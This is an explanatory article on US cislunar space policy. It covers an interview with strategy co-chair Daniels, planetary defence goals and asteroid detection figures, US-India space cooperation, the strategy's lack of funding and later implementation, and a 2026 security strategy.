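The strategy opens with a promise that the United States will lead the world in exploring cislunar space. Casey Dreier, The Planetary Society's chief of space policy, asked what "lead" could mean for a country that had reached the Moon first. Daniels gave what he called a personal opinion. He cited a 1961 memo by the NASA administrator and the defence secretary that helped bring about the Apollo programme. They had recognised that human spaceflight captures people's imagination around the world and that this matters for foreign policy. Daniels thought this was still true, but he also defined leadership as being the kind of country that others want to work with. He compared today's partnerships to the early years of Starfleet, the space service in *Star Trek*.

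Daniels also made the more practical argument that it is "arguably" in America's interest to make the Moon accessible to more of humanity. He reasoned that the United States wants the international rules it supports on Earth to extend into space, and that rules are easier to uphold when many of those present already follow them. If tracking, navigation and communications become cheap at the Moon, more countries, universities and companies can go.

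Daniels did not explain how the United States would lower the barriers only for actors that follow the rules. He praised the American habit of giving away navigation signals and similar information, but anyone with a receiver can use a free signal, including those who break the rules. His argument holds if most newcomers are friendly or at least law-abiding, which is plausible for the ones he had in mind, such as Europe, Japan and universities.

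Dreier then asked whether the strategy was fundamentally a reaction to China's rise as a space power. Daniels said the intention was "the opposite of reactive", and that governments should imagine good futures and work towards them. But he immediately turned to China's conduct, saying that it combines its civil and military space programmes, had blown up a satellite in a weapons test, and had built islands in international waters and militarised them after saying it would not. He did not want to see such behaviour repeated in space.

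Dreier pressed the point, arguing that something must have changed since NASA wound down its Moon programme about ten years earlier. Daniels agreed with much of this and accepted that countries would keep using spaceflight to signal to each other. But he said that many others were going to the Moon too, and he saw this as an American strength because the United States would go with NASA, private institutions and allies around the world, while China would go with a government programme.

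His answer is partly convincing. The working group did not mention China in the strategy, and tracking and navigation would be useful on a busy Moon even if China did not go there. But Daniels's examples show that Chinese behaviour was one reason for wanting rules early. In the terms of his 2020 paper, the strategy gives more weight to international order than to primacy. In the interview, he did not propose the civil contacts with China that he had linked to international order, and the Wolf Amendment would have limited what his office could do about them.

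### Asteroids, lunar maps and India

With Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, Daniels also co-chaired the group that produced the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023). The document updated a 2018 plan and set six goals for ten years: find and track more asteroids and comets, model their effects better, develop missions to inspect and deflect them, cooperate with other countries, practise emergency procedures, and improve coordination between agencies.

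In 2022 NASA's DART mission struck an asteroid and changed its orbit, which no one had done before. Daniels and OSTP policy analyst Riikonen cited that success when they announced the strategy, but wrote that astronomers had catalogued less than half of the objects able to do serious damage. That figure makes the catalogue sound more complete than it is, because the share catalogued depends heavily on the objects' size.

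| Size of object | Estimated number | Possible damage | Share found by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | up to 1,000 | global | about 95% |
| Over 140 m | up to 25,000 | regional | about 42% |
| Over 50 m | more than 230,000 | a dense urban area | under 8% |

Smaller objects can hurt people too. In 2013 an undetected asteroid about the size of a house exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,600 people.

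NASA published its own planetary defence plan on April 18, 2023, about two weeks after the White House document, according to Universe Today's *Here's How NASA is Planning to Protect Earth From Asteroids and Comets*. An agency can't write such a plan that quickly, so the two were evidently being prepared at the same time. NASA had run a planetary defence office since 2016, but cislunar policy had no equivalent office, which may help explain why its follow-up took so much longer.

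Daniels wrote about the Moon again in a White House blog post in August 2023, just after India's Chandrayaan-3 became the first spacecraft to land near the lunar south pole. He reported that the government was coordinating work on gravity and geology maps, a common system of lunar coordinates, and time standards for the Earth and the Moon. He compared these to GPS, which made hundreds of applications possible once it was open to everyone, and to standard time, which let more trains run safely between North American cities. He also wrote that private companies were starting new businesses in response to the government's planning. He didn't name any of the companies, and he had an interest in making this claim because he chaired the group that wrote the strategy.

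Daniels's job also included India, according to the later CISAC biography. In January 2023 the American and Indian national security advisers held the first meeting of a joint initiative on critical and emerging technology. The heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation attended, according to the White House fact sheet *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023). In June President Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to cooperate across all sectors of space. India also signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-backed principles for civil exploration. Senior officials from both countries met at NASA's Johnson Space Center in December 2024 to mark the progress since then, according to the White House's *The United States and India Advance Growing Space Partnership* (2024). Daniels may have prepared some of this work, but the biography does not connect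 him to any specific agreement.

### A strategy without money

The cislunar working group left all spending to the ordinary budget process. That leaves room to doubt that its strategy changes much, since NASA and the other agencies do what Congress pays them to do. Dreier raised the point by asking whether the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which draws up the president's budget, had seen the strategy. Daniels said he was "tied at the hip to OMB" and did not have unlimited money.

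Daniels thought agencies could do a good deal without new money. They could avoid duplicating each other's work, publish data they were already collecting, and carry out planned projects in ways that served more users. For example, NASA has to build navigation and communications for its own astronauts, and if it uses open standards, others can connect to the same system. To put the strategy into practice, the White House would give each agency some areas to focus on, the agency would reply with a plan, and the two would negotiate. Daniels expected to work out this process over the next few months. He suggested judging the strategy by whether its ideas appeared in the work of NASA, the National Science Foundation and other agencies within a year or two.

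By that test, the results were mixed. The inexpensive parts moved forward. In April 2024 the government told agencies to establish a standard lunar time, and in December it issued a policy on lunar reference systems, the shared coordinates needed for maps and navigation.

The more expensive proposals made less progress. In 2022 the working group wrote that the government would develop and maintain a catalogue of objects in cislunar space. Two years later, in the action plan, the National Science and Technology Council asked agencies only to identify the resources a catalogue would require. The working group had also promised demonstrations of new sensors, but the council called for an assessment of existing ones and a study of useful orbits. This pattern fits the sceptic's prediction, though money may not be the only reason for it, since tracking objects near the Moon is technically hard.

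The plan appeared in December 2024, 25 months after the strategy. It covers five years and assigns a lead agency to each action, but does not specify funding amounts. It also calls for proposing an International Lunar Year to the UN General Assembly by 2026 and holding it by the end of the decade.

Lindsay Millard, OSTP's Assistant Director for Space Security, now chaired the working group, so this document should not be credited to Daniels. Millard had earlier sat on the planetary defence group for the Pentagon's Research and Engineering office, where Daniels had once been Technical Director for AI. The similar title suggests Millard succeeded Daniels at OSTP sometime after August 2023.

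### Cislunar space in the 2026 strategy

On August 18, 2026, the Trump administration released the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), the first White House document with that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). The strategy still covers cislunar space, but now mainly for military purposes. Space is one of its three priorities for military superiority, along with undersea warfare and AI, and the United States is to be able to "detect, characterize, and counter threats" from very low orbit through cislunar space.

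Detecting and characterising objects is much the same task as the tracking Daniels's group wanted, but countering them is new. In 2022 the main reasons for tracking were safety and openness, and the group planned to share the data on a civilian platform.

Other cislunar aims partly remain, though the International Lunar Year is not mentioned. The 2026 list of critical technologies includes "access to and use of cislunar space," space nuclear power and crewed spaceflight. It also includes navigation and timing, but without mentioning a lunar system. The administration still wants partners, but it describes them as a "force multiplier" for outcompeting adversaries, a narrower reason than the one Daniels gave. It also wants to shape international standards and sees value in some mutual restraint, such as the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

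In the terms of Daniels's 2020 paper, primacy has moved ahead of international order. However, the two strategies differ in scope. The 2026 document is about national security, so the absence of lunar science from it proves little about the civil programme. In March 2026 NASA announced an ambitious timetable for a Moon base that would use nuclear power to get through the long lunar night at the south pole, according to Nuclear News' *OSTP memo guides space nuclear plan* (2026). The announcement followed President Trump's December 2025 order, "Ensuring American Space Superiority".
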